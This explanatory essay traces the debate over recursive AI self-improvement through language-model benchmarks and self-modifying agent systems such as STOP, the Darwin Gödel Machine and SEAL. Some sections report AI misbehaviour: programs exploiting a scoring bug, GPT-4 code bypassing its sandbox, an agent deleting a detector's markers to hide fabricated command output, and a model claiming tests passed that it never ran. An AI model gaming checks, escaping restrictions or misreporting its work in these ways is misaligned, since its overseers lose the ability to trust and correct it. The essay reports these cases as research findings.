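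The model also keeps recalcitrance constant. Suppose instead that above 1.5 each improvement becomes harder in proportion to the AI's capability, as Benthall suggested it might. The climb from 1.5 to 10 then takes about 5.5 years whichever ability comes first, so even with the code-first AI, people have several years between when it passes human level and when it reaches 10. *The low hanging fruit of AI self improvement* divides the work of building AI into categories and proposes that in each one an AI is at first too weak to help much, then gets back more than it puts in, and finally runs short of improvements. Because each category has its own curve, an AI might speed up and slow down several times, and somebody who saw only one slow stretch could easily mistake it for the end of the AI's improvement.

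People's effort is unlikely to stay constant either. Bostrom expected interest and investment to increase once an AI reached human level. If that doubled the human contribution to 0.2 a year, the five-year plateau would shrink to two and a half years. More money doesn't always speed up progress, though. The organizer of the reading group compared government funding for renewable energy with several measures of technical progress. Funding rose steeply around 1980, but the measures responded surprisingly little, and some followed almost straight lines. This is only one example, which the organizer didn't investigate further.

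Finally, the model describes an AI's capability with a single number, although Goertzel and Yudkowsky were arguing about two different abilities. A real AI might program better than almost anyone but be poor at deciding which experiments are worth running. Better programming would then add little to its progress until its judgment improved, yet its average score for the two abilities would be well past the point where the model predicts a takeoff.

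## Language models: human text first, code afterwards

A language model is a program that produces text by repeatedly predicting what comes next, and chatbots such as ChatGPT run on one. Neither Goertzel nor Yudkowsky had anything like it in mind in 2002. But language models are the first machines to do well at both human subjects and programming, so they provide the best evidence so far about which comes first. Researchers have tested both abilities for several years, so we can tell them apart.

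### How a language model learns

Developers start with an enormous collection of text and a network whose weights are random numbers. They split the text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. The network reads a passage and assigns a probability to every token that might come next. If it gave the actual next token a probability of p, its error is

error = −ln p

and the training program adjusts each weight slightly in the direction that lowers the error. Suppose a bookkeeping manual contains the sentence "Record the rent as an expense." A model that gave "expense" a probability of 0.01 has an error of 4.6, and one that gave it 0.5 has an error of 0.69. Learning common phrases helps a little, but to do well across many manuals the model has to pick up something of how bookkeeping works, although nobody ever states the rules to it as rules.

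The collection also includes a great deal of public program code, which the training program treats as more text. After a line that starts a loop over the items in a shopping basket, the next line probably does something with an item. OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) describes how regular the improvement is. OpenAI predicted GPT-4's final error from smaller models that had used at most a ten-thousandth of the computing. It fitted the formula

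L(C) = aC^b + c

where L is the average error, C is the amount of computing, and a, b and c are constants. Since b is negative, the first term shrinks as computing grows, while c is the error that remains however much computing the developers use. If b were −0.05 (an invented value), ten thousand times the computing would reduce the first term to about 63 per cent of what it was. The prediction was very accurate, and the text on which OpenAI tested it was its own program code, which it had kept out of the training data. GPT-4 thus got better at predicting code through the same general process that taught it prose, without a built-in sense for code.

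Next, people rate the model's answers, and the developers train it to give the kind of answers people prefer. This made GPT-4 better at doing what users wanted but seems to have added little knowledge. On multiple-choice exam questions, the model did equally well on average before and after this training.

Developers have since relied heavily on another kind of training, by trial and reward. They give the model a task that a computer can check, such as fixing a faulty program that comes with a set of tests. The model might write sixteen repairs, of which three pass. The training program then adjusts the weights to make repairs like those three more likely. A researcher at METR (2026), a non-profit that measures what AI systems can do, points out that developers can use anything a computer can grade automatically for this kind of training.

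### Weights, training code and scaffold

A working AI agent also has a scaffold, the software that runs the commands the model proposes and shows it the results. The scaffold affects how well the agent does. When METR (2026) ran five models on the same tasks with two sets of evaluation software, two of them, GPT-4o and o3, scored significantly higher with one set than with the other. Programs that rewrite their own agent code change the scaffold and usually leave the model's weights unchanged.

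Yudkowsky's 1999 definition of seed AI requires an AI to understand its own source code. A language model can already do this fairly well if "source code" means the program that trains it. Such programs are short, and people have published many of them. But the training program only specifies how to adjust the weights, and contains nothing about bookkeeping or the capital of France. Similarly, a biologist may understand how neurons change their connections without knowing what a particular person remembers.

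The model could also open the file that holds its weights, but it would find billions of unlabelled numbers. Its answer to a question such as the capital of France depends on a great many weights, most of which also contribute to other answers. Eurisko had an easier task because its rules had named slots, but even Eurisko changed its own code successfully only where people had labelled the purpose of each piece. Yudkowsky's remark that an AI lives right next to source code is therefore true of a language model's training program and scaffold, but not of most of what the model knows.

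Asking the model how it works helps only a little. In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (2025), Lindsey and colleagues at Anthropic traced how Claude 3.5 Haiku added 36 and 59. One set of internal features estimated the rough size of the sum while another computed its last digit, and together they produced 95. When the researchers asked the model how it got the answer, it described carrying the one, the method taught in school. It had apparently learned to explain addition from people's explanations, which don't describe the method it had learned to use.

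Later that year, in *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*, Lindsey inserted the pattern of activity for a known concept into a model and asked whether it noticed an unusual thought. Claude Opus 4.1, one of the two best performers, detected and named the concept in about a fifth of trials at the most favourable setting. This is some evidence that a model can report on its own states, and newer models may do it better. But being able to report a passing thought is far from knowing which weights to change in order to think better.

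An AI could still redesign itself without being able to read its weights. People can't read them either, yet they regularly produce better models by changing the training program, the data or the amount of computing and then testing the result. An AI using this method would need a training run for each attempt, so it would lose much of the speed that Yudkowsky expected from direct access to its own workings.

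### Exams in March 2023 and bug reports in October

In *GPT Takes the Bar Exam* (December 2022), Bommarito and Katz gave GPT-3.5 a practice version of the multiple-choice part of the bar exam for American lawyers. It got 50.3 per cent right, compared with the 25 per cent expected from guessing, and reached a passing standard in evidence and torts. They predicted that a language model would soon pass the whole multiple-choice part.

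GPT-4 came out three months later. OpenAI reported that it scored at about the 90th percentile on a full simulated bar exam, including the essays, compared with about the 10th for GPT-3.5. It also scored 86.4 per cent on a multiple-choice test of 57 academic and professional subjects, and got the top mark on American high-school exams in biology, psychology and art history. OpenAI had not trained it specifically for the exams.

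The same model was weak at programming. Its rating on the programming contest website Codeforces was below the 5th percentile. On LeetCode, a site with practice problems, it solved 31 of 41 easy problems, 21 of 80 medium ones and 3 of 45 hard ones. It could write small functions, and solved 67 per cent of a set of short Python exercises.

Repairing real software was harder still. *SWE-bench*, published in October 2023, collected 2,294 problems that users had reported in 12 popular Python projects, along with the programmers' repairs. Given the project's code and the report, a model had to change the code to fix the problem. Many repairs required coordinated changes in several files. Claude 2, the best model tested, solved 1.96 per cent, or about 45 problems.

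Comparing the 90th percentile with 1.96 per cent is not quite fair, because an exam question comes with all the facts the candidate needs, whereas a bug report refers to a large project that somebody has to explore. Claude 2 might have done just as badly with a real lawyer's files. *Caveat Lector* (2024) objects that passing the bar exam once is little evidence of how GPT-4 would handle real legal problems, though it calls the performance impressive because part of the exam requires candidates to draft memos about complicated situations.

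It is fairer to compare GPT-4's bar exam with its programming contests, since both consist of set problems. But percentiles depend on who else takes the test. *A Llama walks into the 'Bar'* (2025) summarizes a critique by Eric Martínez, who found that the 90th percentile came from a comparison with people who took the Illinois exam in February, many of whom had failed in July. The graders also didn't use the standard marking scheme, and nobody outside OpenAI could check whether the questions had been in the training data. Codeforces contestants, by contrast, are mostly people who enjoy programming enough to compete. The percentiles therefore probably overstated the gap, but it was still real, because GPT-4 passed the bar exam on the corrected figures too, and solving 3 of 45 hard problems is a poor result whoever else is competing.

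GPT-4's other results give some support to Goertzel's claim that conversation takes broad knowledge and mostly simple thinking, while programming takes long chains of reasoning. The model excelled at art history but scored between the 6th and 12th percentiles in a school mathematics competition. The pattern has exceptions, since the model did poorly in English literature and rather well on the mathematics section of a college entrance test, but it fits his claim better than his sentence about the dogs did.

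Exam scores also might not show comprehension, since a model could have memorized the answers. OpenAI tried to rule this out by scoring GPT-4 with and without the questions it found in the training data, and reporting the lower score. Reworded questions could have escaped the search, but they are unlikely to account for good marks in so many subjects. A more serious limitation is that GPT-4 did not learn from experience. A student who reads a chapter on Monday can use it on Friday, but GPT-4 would need to be given the chapter again, because reading it did not change the model's weights.

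GPT-4 took in most of its human knowledge in bulk during training. Language models therefore used up much of Bostrom's content overhang before they could repair ordinary software.

### How coding improved

OpenAI released a cleaner version of the test, SWE-bench Verified, in August 2024. Software engineers had reviewed 1,699 of the problems and kept 500. Each problem has one set of hidden tests that fails until the bug is fixed and another that checks that the fix hasn't broken anything else. OpenAI reported in *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) that the best score had risen from 74.9 to 80.9 per cent in six months. The selection of problems makes these scores hard to compare with Claude 2's, but it can explain at most a small part of the large rise since then.

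That report, from February 2026, also announced that OpenAI would stop using the test. Its engineers had examined 138 problems that the model o3 did not solve consistently in 64 attempts, and found serious flaws in 59.4 per cent of them, or 82 problems. Some tests demanded details that the description never mentioned. In one case, a correct repair would fail unless it happened to include a function named "get_annotation". If a model solved every other problem but none of these 82, it would score

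(500 − 82)/500 = 83.6 per cent

so a score of 80.9 was already close to the most that an honest model could be expected to get.

GPT-5.2 solved 31 problems that OpenAI considered almost impossible to solve as described. In its reasoning on one of them, it recalled an option, "edit_only", that the problem didn't mention but the project's later release notes did. OpenAI also found that GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash could each reproduce some of the original repairs or problem descriptions from memory. Epoch AI, an organization that tracks AI progress, now labels the test "Flawed" on its *SWE-bench Verified* page.

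Because of the leak, the last few points of improvement are almost meaningless as a measure of skill. The leak also supports Goertzel's view of how a machine would learn to program, because the models had trained on other people's code so thoroughly that they could reproduce it from memory.

### Longer tasks

A different measure avoids the problem of a maximum score, at least until the tasks run out. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025) introduced the 50 per cent time horizon, the length of task that a model completes half the time, where length means how long a skilled person takes. The researchers timed people on a range of tasks, mostly in software, and fitted a curve to each model's results. In a simplified form, the chance of success on a task of length t is

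P(t) = 1/(1 + (t/h)^s)

where h is the horizon and s determines how steeply success falls off. For a model with a horizon of 60 minutes and an s of 1, the formula gives 80 per cent on a 15-minute task and 20 per cent on a four-hour one.

METR's revised horizons, published in January 2026, were 3.5 minutes for GPT-4, an hour for Claude 3.7 Sonnet, about three and a half hours for GPT-5, and 5 hours 20 minutes for Claude Opus 4.5. The horizon had doubled about every 196 days since 2019, but every 89 days since 2024. These figures are approximate because METR corrected an error in its calculations in March. Claude Opus 4.6, released in February, reached about 12 hours, but Lee (2026), in *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance*, notes that METR's margin of error ran from 5 hours to 66. The model had solved some of the hardest tasks available, so there were few left that could establish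 an upper limit.

A two-hour horizon refers to tasks that take people two hours, and the model usually finishes them much faster. Its 50% success rate is an average across such tasks. According to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, GPT-5 always succeeded on about a third of the tasks near its horizon, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. The people METR timed were new to each project. Someone who already knew the code would often need less time, so an eight-hour horizon covers less than a day of an experienced employee's work.

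The lengths of the longest tasks are the least certain. In January, METR had timed people on only 5 of the 31 tasks it thought would take eight hours or more, and had estimated the rest. Using one method, METR (2026) later estimated that correcting for errors in task length would lower the best models' horizons by about 30 per cent, but the right correction could have been anything from nothing to 60 per cent. Horizons also vary greatly by type of task. The METR researcher's note on the method's limits gives horizons 40 to 100 times shorter for using a computer by looking at the screen, and only about two minutes for a model making coffee in the real world, which would be too short for Wozniak's test.

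Witkin's more basic criticism, in *Against the METR graph*, is that the tasks are too artificial to show much about real work, because a computer can score them, they involve no cooperation or competition with others, and mistakes seldom have serious consequences. He also thinks the sample of people is too small and biased. A rise from minutes to hours on the same kind of task is a real change, so he goes too far in concluding that we learn almost nothing from the measure. However, when a computer can score a task, developers can train models on similar tasks, so the horizon probably rises faster than ability at work that is harder to grade.

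METR's next update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), appeared on 20 November 2026 with much longer tasks and some that require judgment. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026), citing The Information, reports that models such as GPT-6 Astra can now finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and that the time horizon doubles roughly every 3.6 months. Models did much worse on the tasks that require judgment. *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (Newsroom America, 2026) reports that models designed new tests for AI systems and METR's staff found none of them useful. Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

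The pattern is similar for work inside companies. Naam's *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* compares forecasts based on METR's chart with OpenAI's data on its own research tasks. He found that the length of task OpenAI's models completed 80 per cent of the time grew far more slowly between June and October than the forecasts implied. Four months is a short period, and people give a model different tasks as it improves, but the data do come from tasks that people wanted done.

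| Date | Human knowledge | Programming |
|---|---|---|
| December 2022 | GPT-3.5: 50.3% on a practice multiple-choice bar exam | |
| March 2023 | GPT-4: passes a simulated bar exam; 86.4% on a test of 57 subjects | GPT-4: 3 of 45 hard problems; horizon of 3.5 minutes |
| October 2023 | | Claude 2: 1.96% on SWE-bench |
| August 2025 | | GPT-5: horizon of about 3.5 hours; best score on SWE-bench Verified about 75% |
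| February 2026 | | Claude Opus 4.6: horizon of about 12 hours; best score on SWE-bench Verified 80.9% |
| November 2026 | Models fall short of people at scoring philosophical arguments | GPT-6 Astra: horizon of about a working week |

### The predictions of 2002

Goertzel's main prediction has held up. Language models could use a great deal of human knowledge by March 2023, and more than three and a half years later none has redesigned itself into something much more intelligent without people directing the work. Even at Anthropic, where AI now speeds up research considerably, human researchers remain in control, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*. Nobody knows yet whether "well before" will turn out to mean five years or thirty.

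Goertzel was also largely right that a machine would learn to program from other people's code. But he overestimated the need for conversation and collaboration. Language models learned to program mostly by reading, and no teacher corrected them until later.

Yudkowsky was wrong to predict that "nothing will happen" unless the builders knew in advance how the learning would work. Developers chose a general learning method and supplied text and computing power, and the models learned methods of proof and programming that their developers could not have written down. His prediction might still have held for any computer Goertzel could have afforded in 2002, because the method needed an enormous amount of computing.

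His prediction that understanding of code would run well ahead of understanding of language "at any given point" fails for GPT-4, which was much better at human subjects than at programming. The models of late 2026 may seem to fit it better, since they are stronger at coding than at judgment about research, but that kind of judgment isn't the same as understanding language. The coding tests also depend on language. A SWE-bench problem begins with somebody's complaint, usually in English, and a model that couldn't understand it wouldn't know what to repair.

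Yudkowsky's best reason for expecting code to come first was that an AI can experiment with it using few resources. That turned out to explain why coding later improved so fast, but code didn't come first because a learner gains very little from experiments until some of them succeed. Suppose, using invented numbers, that a model that has read nothing writes a working program once in a trillion attempts, and each attempt takes a hundredth of a second. Its first success would take about 317 years. If reading human code raises the chance to one in a hundred, the first success takes about a second. Human text made successes frequent enough to learn from, and experimenting then improved the models beyond what reading alone had achieved.

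He had also argued that an AI could find its own solutions to programming problems without needing the human ones. OpenAI's audit of SWE-bench Verified indirectly supports this. In 35.5 per cent of the problems OpenAI examined, the tests required particular implementation details and so rejected many repairs that worked. A program can be correct without resembling the human version, but an AI that works for people often has to follow their conventions too.

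His worry about concepts that depend on human senses was only partly justified. Models trained mainly on text learned to discuss rain and umbrellas sensibly without sensing either. They have difficulty when they have to act, as in the two-minute horizon for making coffee, but they have still learned law and biology from books.

Yudkowsky and Goertzel were not describing language models, and nobody has finished either man's design, so the history of language models is limited evidence against them. Developers also chose the order in which these models learned. They began with human text because there was so much of it, and added large-scale training by trial and reward once the models were good enough to benefit. A machine with the sense for code that Yudkowsky proposed might have succeeded at its first experiments without reading anything, and then code could have come first.

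## Programs that rewrite their own agent code

The German AI researcher Jürgen Schmidhuber had already designed a machine that would start with code and would not need to read human writing. His paper *Gödel Machines* (2003) describes a program that may rewrite any part of itself, but only after it has proved that the rewrite is worthwhile. He named it after the logician Kurt Gödel, whose work on self-referential statements inspired the design.

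The program starts with two parts. One deals with the outside world, using any ordinary learning method, and the other searches for proofs about possible rewrites. The machine carries out a rewrite once it has proved that

utility of switching now > utility of leaving the program as it is

where utility is the total reward it can expect over the rest of its life. The right-hand side includes whatever the machine might discover if it kept searching. Suppose a rewrite would raise the expected reward from 100 to 110, but the unmodified machine would find one worth 120 next week. Leaving the program alone is then worth about 120, so the machine cannot prove that it should switch, and it waits. Schmidhuber concluded that any rewrite it does make is the best available, given its resources and its initial way of searching.

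Schmidhuber's Gödel machine can also rewrite its own proof searcher, so this would be strong self-improvement. Its builders must supply axioms that describe the hardware, the program, the rewards and the environment. In one of Schmidhuber's examples, the reward rises by 3 whenever two bits of memory are both 1, and only the outside world can set those bits. Eurisko had no such safeguard when one of its rules began claiming credit for other rules' discoveries.

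According to *Hyper Algorithm Design Agent* (2026), a workable Gödel machine remained out of reach until capable language-model agents arrived, and the best-known of the workable versions dropped the requirement to prove that a rewrite would help. Part of the difficulty is that, as Gödel showed, any consistent set of axioms rich enough for arithmetic leaves some true statements without a proof, so the machine has to ignore some rewrites that would help it. Schmidhuber wasn't troubled by this, because he thought people couldn't do much with an unprovable improvement either, but people often adopt changes based on tests.

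Schmidhuber could reply that the machine only has to prove that a rewrite will help on average, because utility is an expected value, but even that is too much to ask of a practical system. *Darwin Gödel Machine* (Zhang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a programming agent that might gain from an extra tool for running tests. Whether the tool helps depends on how the agent's language model was trained and what the agent is working on, and a tool that suits one setup may confuse the agent in another. A proof would have to establish how a model with billions of weights will use the tool in projects that nobody has described yet.

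### A program that improves programs, applied to itself

*Self-Taught Optimizer (STOP)* (Zelikman, Lorch and colleagues, 2023) used a score where Schmidhuber had required a proof. The language models it used are now several generations old, so the scores are outdated, but the loop is still a clear example of a program that rewrites its own code.

An improver, in their sense, is a short program that takes another program and a way of scoring it. It asks a language model for several better versions and returns the one with the highest score. The team wrote the first improver, I₀, by hand. Because an improver is itself a program, it can work on its own code:

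I₁ = I₀(I₀), I₂ = I₁(I₁), and so on.

An improver's score is the average score of the programs it produces. In the main experiment, those programs had to predict the labels of new ten-bit strings from a set of labelled examples. A hidden rule picks some of the positions, say the second, fifth and ninth, and labels a string 1 if an odd number of those bits are 1, and 0 otherwise. A few labels are wrong.

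With GPT-4 as the language model, the average score rose over the first few rounds. An improver that GPT-4 had refined on this puzzle also beat the original on five other problems. The score rose from 21.2 to 75.1 per cent on one of them, a standard problem in logic, but only from 20.6 to 22.1 per cent on another.

With GPT-3.5 or Mixtral, a smaller open model, performance got worse. Only 3 of GPT-3.5's 25 runs produced an improvement of at least 3 per cent. Being good at the puzzle evidently did not make a model good at improving the improver, since GPT-3.5 had scored 65 per cent with the hand-written improver, compared with GPT-4's 61. GPT-4 scored lower mainly because it tended to write elaborate programs that ran out of time.

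GPT-3.5's ideas were mostly reasonable. It proposed the established methods of genetic algorithms and local search, but its versions were too simple or didn't work. It had presumably learned of these methods from human writing, so it had some of the relevant knowledge but lacked the skill to program them well. This fits Goertzel's order, in which human knowledge comes first, and suggests that such knowledge is not enough. The comparison can't isolate one cause, however, because GPT-4 was better than GPT-3.5 at both reading and coding. GPT-4 made fewer substantial improvements when the team described the scoring function in English instead of showing its source code, which favours Yudkowsky's view that code is easier for a machine than language.

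The loop also rewarded programs that exploited a flaw in the scoring function. At first the function counted the predictions that matched the right answers and divided by the number of answers. Some programs could return their predictions in an array of the wrong shape, which gave an accuracy of over 1,000 per cent. This can happen if the computer compares every prediction with every answer. With 50 of each, it makes 2,500 comparisons, and if half of them match, the accuracy is 1,250/50 = 25, or 2,500 per cent.

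In a separate test, GPT-4 produced code that bypassed the sandbox, a restriction on what the code could do, in 42 of 10,000 attempts. GPT-4 typically gave efficiency as the reason in the code's comments. Adding a warning made no significant difference.

### The Darwin Gödel Machine

STOP kept only one improver at a time, so a bad rewrite could spoil all later ones. The Darwin Gödel Machine instead keeps an archive of agents. Zhang and colleagues started it with one agent, which ran on Claude 3.5 Sonnet and had two tools, one for running commands and one for viewing and overwriting whole files.

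Each round begins with the choice of a parent from the archive. If an agent solves a fraction α of its test problems and has n children that can still edit code, its chance of selection is proportional to

w = 1/(1 + e^(−10(α − 0.5))) × 1/(1 + n)

An agent that solves half the problems and has four such children gets a weight of 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.1. A weaker agent that solves 40 per cent and has no children gets 0.27, so the program is nearly three times as likely to choose it. This gives agents with few children a chance to turn out useful.

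A separate model, OpenAI's o1, then reads the record of a problem the parent failed to solve and proposes one general improvement. The parent writes the improvement into its own code, which produces a child. The child tries 10 test problems, then 50 more if it can still edit code, and up to 200 in all if it is among the best. It joins the archive if it can edit code, even if it scores below its parent. Nearly half of the children could not.

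After 80 rounds, the best agent solved 50 per cent of the SWE-bench Verified problems it was given, compared with 20 per cent for the first agent. On Polyglot, a set of exercises in several programming languages, the score rose from 14.2 to 30.7 per cent. The agents had given themselves practical new abilities, such as viewing part of a file, replacing a single passage, and making several attempts at a problem before choosing the best. One run on SWE-bench took about two weeks and cost about $22,000.

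The team also ran versions with parts of the system removed or changed. The Polyglot scores in this table come from a subset of the exercises, so they differ slightly from those above.

| Version | SWE-bench | Polyglot |
|---|---|---|
| First agent | 20% | 14% |
| Full system after 80 rounds | 50% | 38% |
| First agent makes every change | 39% | 28% |
| Best agent is always the parent | 39.7% | 30% |
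| No archive | 23% | 14% |

In one version of the system, the first agent makes every change, so its descendants may become better programmers but never modify any agents themselves. That version gained 19 points on SWE-bench, compared with 30 for the full system. The 11-point difference is the best estimate of what recursion added. The full system cost about twice as much to run, but spending more on the other version might not have closed the gap, because its score soon stopped rising.

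Without the archive, the system made hardly any progress on SWE-bench and none on Polyglot. Two ancestors of the best SWE-bench agent did worse than their own parents, so a system that always kept the current leader would have abandoned that lineage.

Some of the gains carried over to other models. With Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the agent evolved on SWE-bench scored 59.5 per cent, while the first agent scored only 19. The result on Polyglot was less encouraging. The agent evolved on that benchmark with o3-mini scored 33.3 per cent when the team switched it to Claude 3.5 Sonnet, barely above the first agent's 32.0 with the same model. Switching models alone had raised the first agent's score from 14.2 to 32.0 per cent, a slightly larger gain than 80 rounds of self-modification had achieved.

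### An agent that removed the evidence

Zhang and colleagues also used the system to correct a fault in Claude 3.5 Sonnet. When its input was very long, the model sometimes wrote out a command and an invented result instead of running the command. In one case it reported that six tests had passed, although it had run none. The team put special markers in the record of every genuine command, so a marker in the model's own text meant that the model was probably imitating a command.

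One agent reached the maximum score of 2.0 after two rewrites. It removed the code that wrote the markers the detector relied on, although its instructions forbade changing them. The fault was still there, but the detector could no longer find it. Like Eurisko, the agent had changed something its score depended on. Another agent scored 1.67 by reducing the fault itself. The team had hidden the detector from the agents, and found that this sort of cheating was more common when agents could see the detector.

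The main experiments also had a possible leak, because o1 could see the hidden tests for the problem it was diagnosing and could in principle have passed on the answers. The team inspected the changes and found no sign of this. Memorized SWE-bench material, which OpenAI later found in newer models, is also unlikely to explain the gain, since the same model took the tests at the start and at the end.

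### Successors of 2026

The Darwin Gödel Machine assumes that an agent that programs well will also produce descendants that program well. The Huxley-Gödel Machine instead estimates an agent's promise from the performance of its descendants. According to *Hierarchical Self-Improvement* (2026), the Huxley-Gödel Machine's designers proved that, under reasonable assumptions, a program with access to the true value of this measure could simulate a Gödel machine. In practice, the program can only estimate that value from the descendants it has tested.

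*Mendel Gödel Machine* (Liu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) describes a system designed to find better evidence about what to change in an agent's code. Earlier systems generally based each rewrite on a single failure. This one can also compare one agent's attempts at several problems, or attempts at the same problem by agents from two different lines of descent. If one agent runs the project's tests before editing and the other doesn't, for example, the comparison may show why only one succeeded. Live-SWE-Agent, described in *Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems* (2026), rewrites its own tools while it is working on a problem.

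The reported scores have risen. *Recursive Self-Improvement on a Budget* (2026) lists the Huxley-Gödel Machine as solving 34 of 60 problems from SWE-bench Verified (56.7 per cent), and a system by Liu and colleagues, apparently the Mendel Gödel Machine, as solving 47 (78.3 per cent). But the second system ran on Qwen3.6, a much newer model than the one behind the original Darwin Gödel Machine, so it is impossible to tell from the scores how much of the gain came from better self-modification.

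The hyperagent is the most important successor to the Darwin Gödel Machine for the question of strong self-improvement. In the Darwin Gödel Machine, people wrote the procedure that decides what an agent should change, and the agents couldn't alter it. In *Hyperagents*, Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2026) put that procedure and the agent that does the tasks into one program, which can edit both. They also tried tasks other than coding. They point out that an agent that gets better at writing poems need not get better at rewriting its own code.

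On Polyglot, the new system's score rose from 8.4 to 26.7 per cent, roughly matching the original system's gain. In another task, it had to predict whether a conference had accepted a research paper. Its median score over five runs rose from 0 to 71 per cent. A version of the Darwin Gödel Machine that the researchers had customized by hand for the task reached 59 per cent, but the difference was not statistically significant. The starting score of 0 is misleading because the first agent failed to put its answers in the required format. Random guessing would get half the decisions right, so much of the rise could have come from learning to use that format.

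A further experiment tested the improver separately. The team took hyperagents that had developed on paper review and on designing rewards for a simulated robot, and gave them 50 rounds to produce a better grader of mathematical olympiad solutions, without letting the improvers change themselves any further. The original improver's median gain was zero, while the experienced ones made substantial gains, almost entirely because they had better methods of making changes. They had learned to keep a lasting memory and track performance. The gap may overstate their advantage somewhat, since the original grader also began with answers in the wrong format, but the result is good evidence that a program can get better at improving programs in a field it hasn't worked on.

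Zhang and colleagues do not claim that the process accelerates. The language model and the tests stayed fixed, as did the rule for choosing parents in the main experiments.

### A model that edits its own weights

SEAL, short for self-adapting language models, changes a language model's weights, which these programs leave alone. Zweiger, Pari and colleagues (2025), in *Self-Adapting Language Models*, compare the model to a student who rewrites a lecture as notes before an exam. The model reads a passage and writes a list of things that follow from it. A training program uses the list to adjust the model's weights, and the model then answers questions without seeing the passage. The team rewards the model for lists that lead to the best answers, so it learns to write more useful ones.

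Before this training, the model answered 32.7 per cent of the questions correctly. Training on the passage alone raised the score only to 33.5. Adding the model's own notes raised it to 39.7, and adding notes by GPT-4.1, a far more capable model, instead raised it to 46.3. After two rounds of learning to write notes, the small model reached 47.0. Further rounds brought diminishing returns.

Each round tried 5 sets of notes on each of 50 passages, and each trial took 30 to 45 seconds. The 250 trials would take two to three hours if run one after another, even with a small model and short passages.

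In a second experiment, a smaller model chose how to train itself on visual puzzles. After practice, 72.5 per cent of its choices led to a correct answer, up from 20 per cent. A human-designed configuration solved all the puzzles, but the researchers had picked puzzles that such a configuration could solve.

SEAL's main weakness is that it forgets earlier material as it learns more. When the model learned one passage after another, its answers about the earlier passages gradually got worse, although they never collapsed completely. *STABLE* (2025) attributes this forgetting to SEAL not testing each change before accepting it. The later system it describes, also called STABLE, does test each change, and can reject a harmful one or reduce its size.

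SEAL's self-modification depends on comprehension from the start. The researchers chose passages that the model could already understand while reading them, and its task was to write notes that would store that understanding in its weights when it trained on them. This design is close to Goertzel's later view that learning and self-programming differ only in degree. It also supports his claim that understanding comes first, since a model that misunderstood a passage would write bad notes and train itself on its mistakes.

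### Why better scaffolds are not yet strong self-improvement

| System | What it rewrites | What stays fixed | Who sets the measure | Whether gains continue |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gödel machine | Any of its software | Hardware | Designers, in axioms | As long as it can prove rewrites useful, in theory |
| STOP | The improver program | Model weights | Researchers, by a scoring function | Rose for a few rounds with GPT-4; fell with weaker models |
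| Darwin Gödel Machine | The agent's tools and workflow | Model weights, archive rules, diagnosis | Researchers, by coding tests | Unknown beyond 80 rounds |
| Hyperagents | The agent and its method of changing agents | Model weights, tests, choice of parents | Researchers, by tests in each field | Rose over 100 rounds outside coding; no acceleration shown |
| SEAL | Model weights, through its own notes | Learning algorithm and network design | Researchers, by questions or puzzles | Diminishing returns after two rounds |

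A hyperagent improves its improver, which is a partial step towards strong self-improvement. But the improver consists of a scaffold and a language model, and most of its reasoning happens in the model. A better scaffold lets the model use more of the ability it already has.

A simple calculation shows how far this can go. Suppose a model solves a certain problem in one attempt out of ten. If the scaffold lets it try twenty times and can recognize a correct answer, the chance of success rises to

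1 − 0.9²⁰ ≈ 88 per cent

If the model has no chance of solving a problem, twenty attempts are no better than one. A good scaffold can sometimes help by splitting the problem into parts the model can solve, so the limit isn't fixed in advance. But the model still has to understand the parts and write the scaffold that splits the problem. If the model's ability stays the same, each round of improvement will probably gain less than the last.

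SEAL avoids this limit in principle, because the model that writes the notes also changes. In practice it adds facts and small skills without making the model much more intelligent. The Darwin Gödel Machine paper says an agent could also rewrite the program that trains its language model, but leaves this out because training is expensive. An agent that succeeded at this would come much closer to redesigning itself.

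Schlak (2026), in *Is It Really Possible That AI Will Soon Go “Foom”?*, reported that no AI could yet make a complete, improved copy of itself. Zitong Yang, whose doctoral thesis was on self-improving AI, told him that people still choose which part of the code to improve. Yang also said that AI is not good enough at verifying its own results, which he called the real gap on the way to autonomous systems. The experiments with edited scaffolds and weights support his view, since researchers supplied every measure of success and agents sometimes raised the score without doing the work. According to *Recursive Self-Improvement on a Budget*, a system called AIDE² addresses this problem by keeping a rewrite only after a hidden evaluation.

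Jeff Clune, who co-wrote the Darwin Gödel Machine and hyperagents papers, was more optimistic. He told Schlak there was about a 10 per cent chance of self-improving AI within two years and a 50 per cent chance within five. He also co-founded Recursive Superintelligence, which has raised more than $650 million to build such AI, so he has a financial interest in that forecast. He thought solutions to all the obstacles already existed and only needed refining. That is plausible for scaffolds, but improving the model itself requires paying for training runs and testing whether each new model is more capable.

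## AI systems doing AI research inside the laboratories

The companies that train the largest language models now use their existing models to prepare and test the next ones. Rai reports in *Anthropic's internal Claude usage value exceeds monthly employee costs* that Anthropic, in a filing for its planned share sale, described Claude as running experiments, generating training data, automating evaluations, and writing and reviewing code. The company called this a feedback loop, since each version of Claude helps build the next.

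Suppose a researcher suspects that Claude would reason better if its training data contained more worked proofs, and asks Claude to test this. Claude writes a program that produces the proofs, trains one small model with them and another without, and compares the two. If the proofs help, she adds them to the training data for the next version. Claude has then helped make a better model, although its own weights haven't changed and nobody has had to understand them. The system improving itself is the whole organization, including its staff, computers and models, so this is the indirect form of self-improvement that Yampolskiy allowed for.

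Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* (June 2026) divides the work into engineering, such as writing code and overseeing training, and research, such as choosing experiments and interpreting the results. Anthropic reports that Claude can often find its own method when given a goal, but remains much worse than people at choosing goals.

### AlphaEvolve and the training of Gemini

Google DeepMind's AlphaEvolve, which Novikov and colleagues described in 2025, shows what a model can contribute when the goal is fixed. People give AlphaEvolve a working program, mark the parts it may change, and supply a second program that scores the results. Gemini models propose changes, and AlphaEvolve tests each one and keeps promising versions for Gemini to build on. The Darwin Gödel Machine works similarly but rewrites its own agent code, whereas AlphaEvolve mostly improves other programs.

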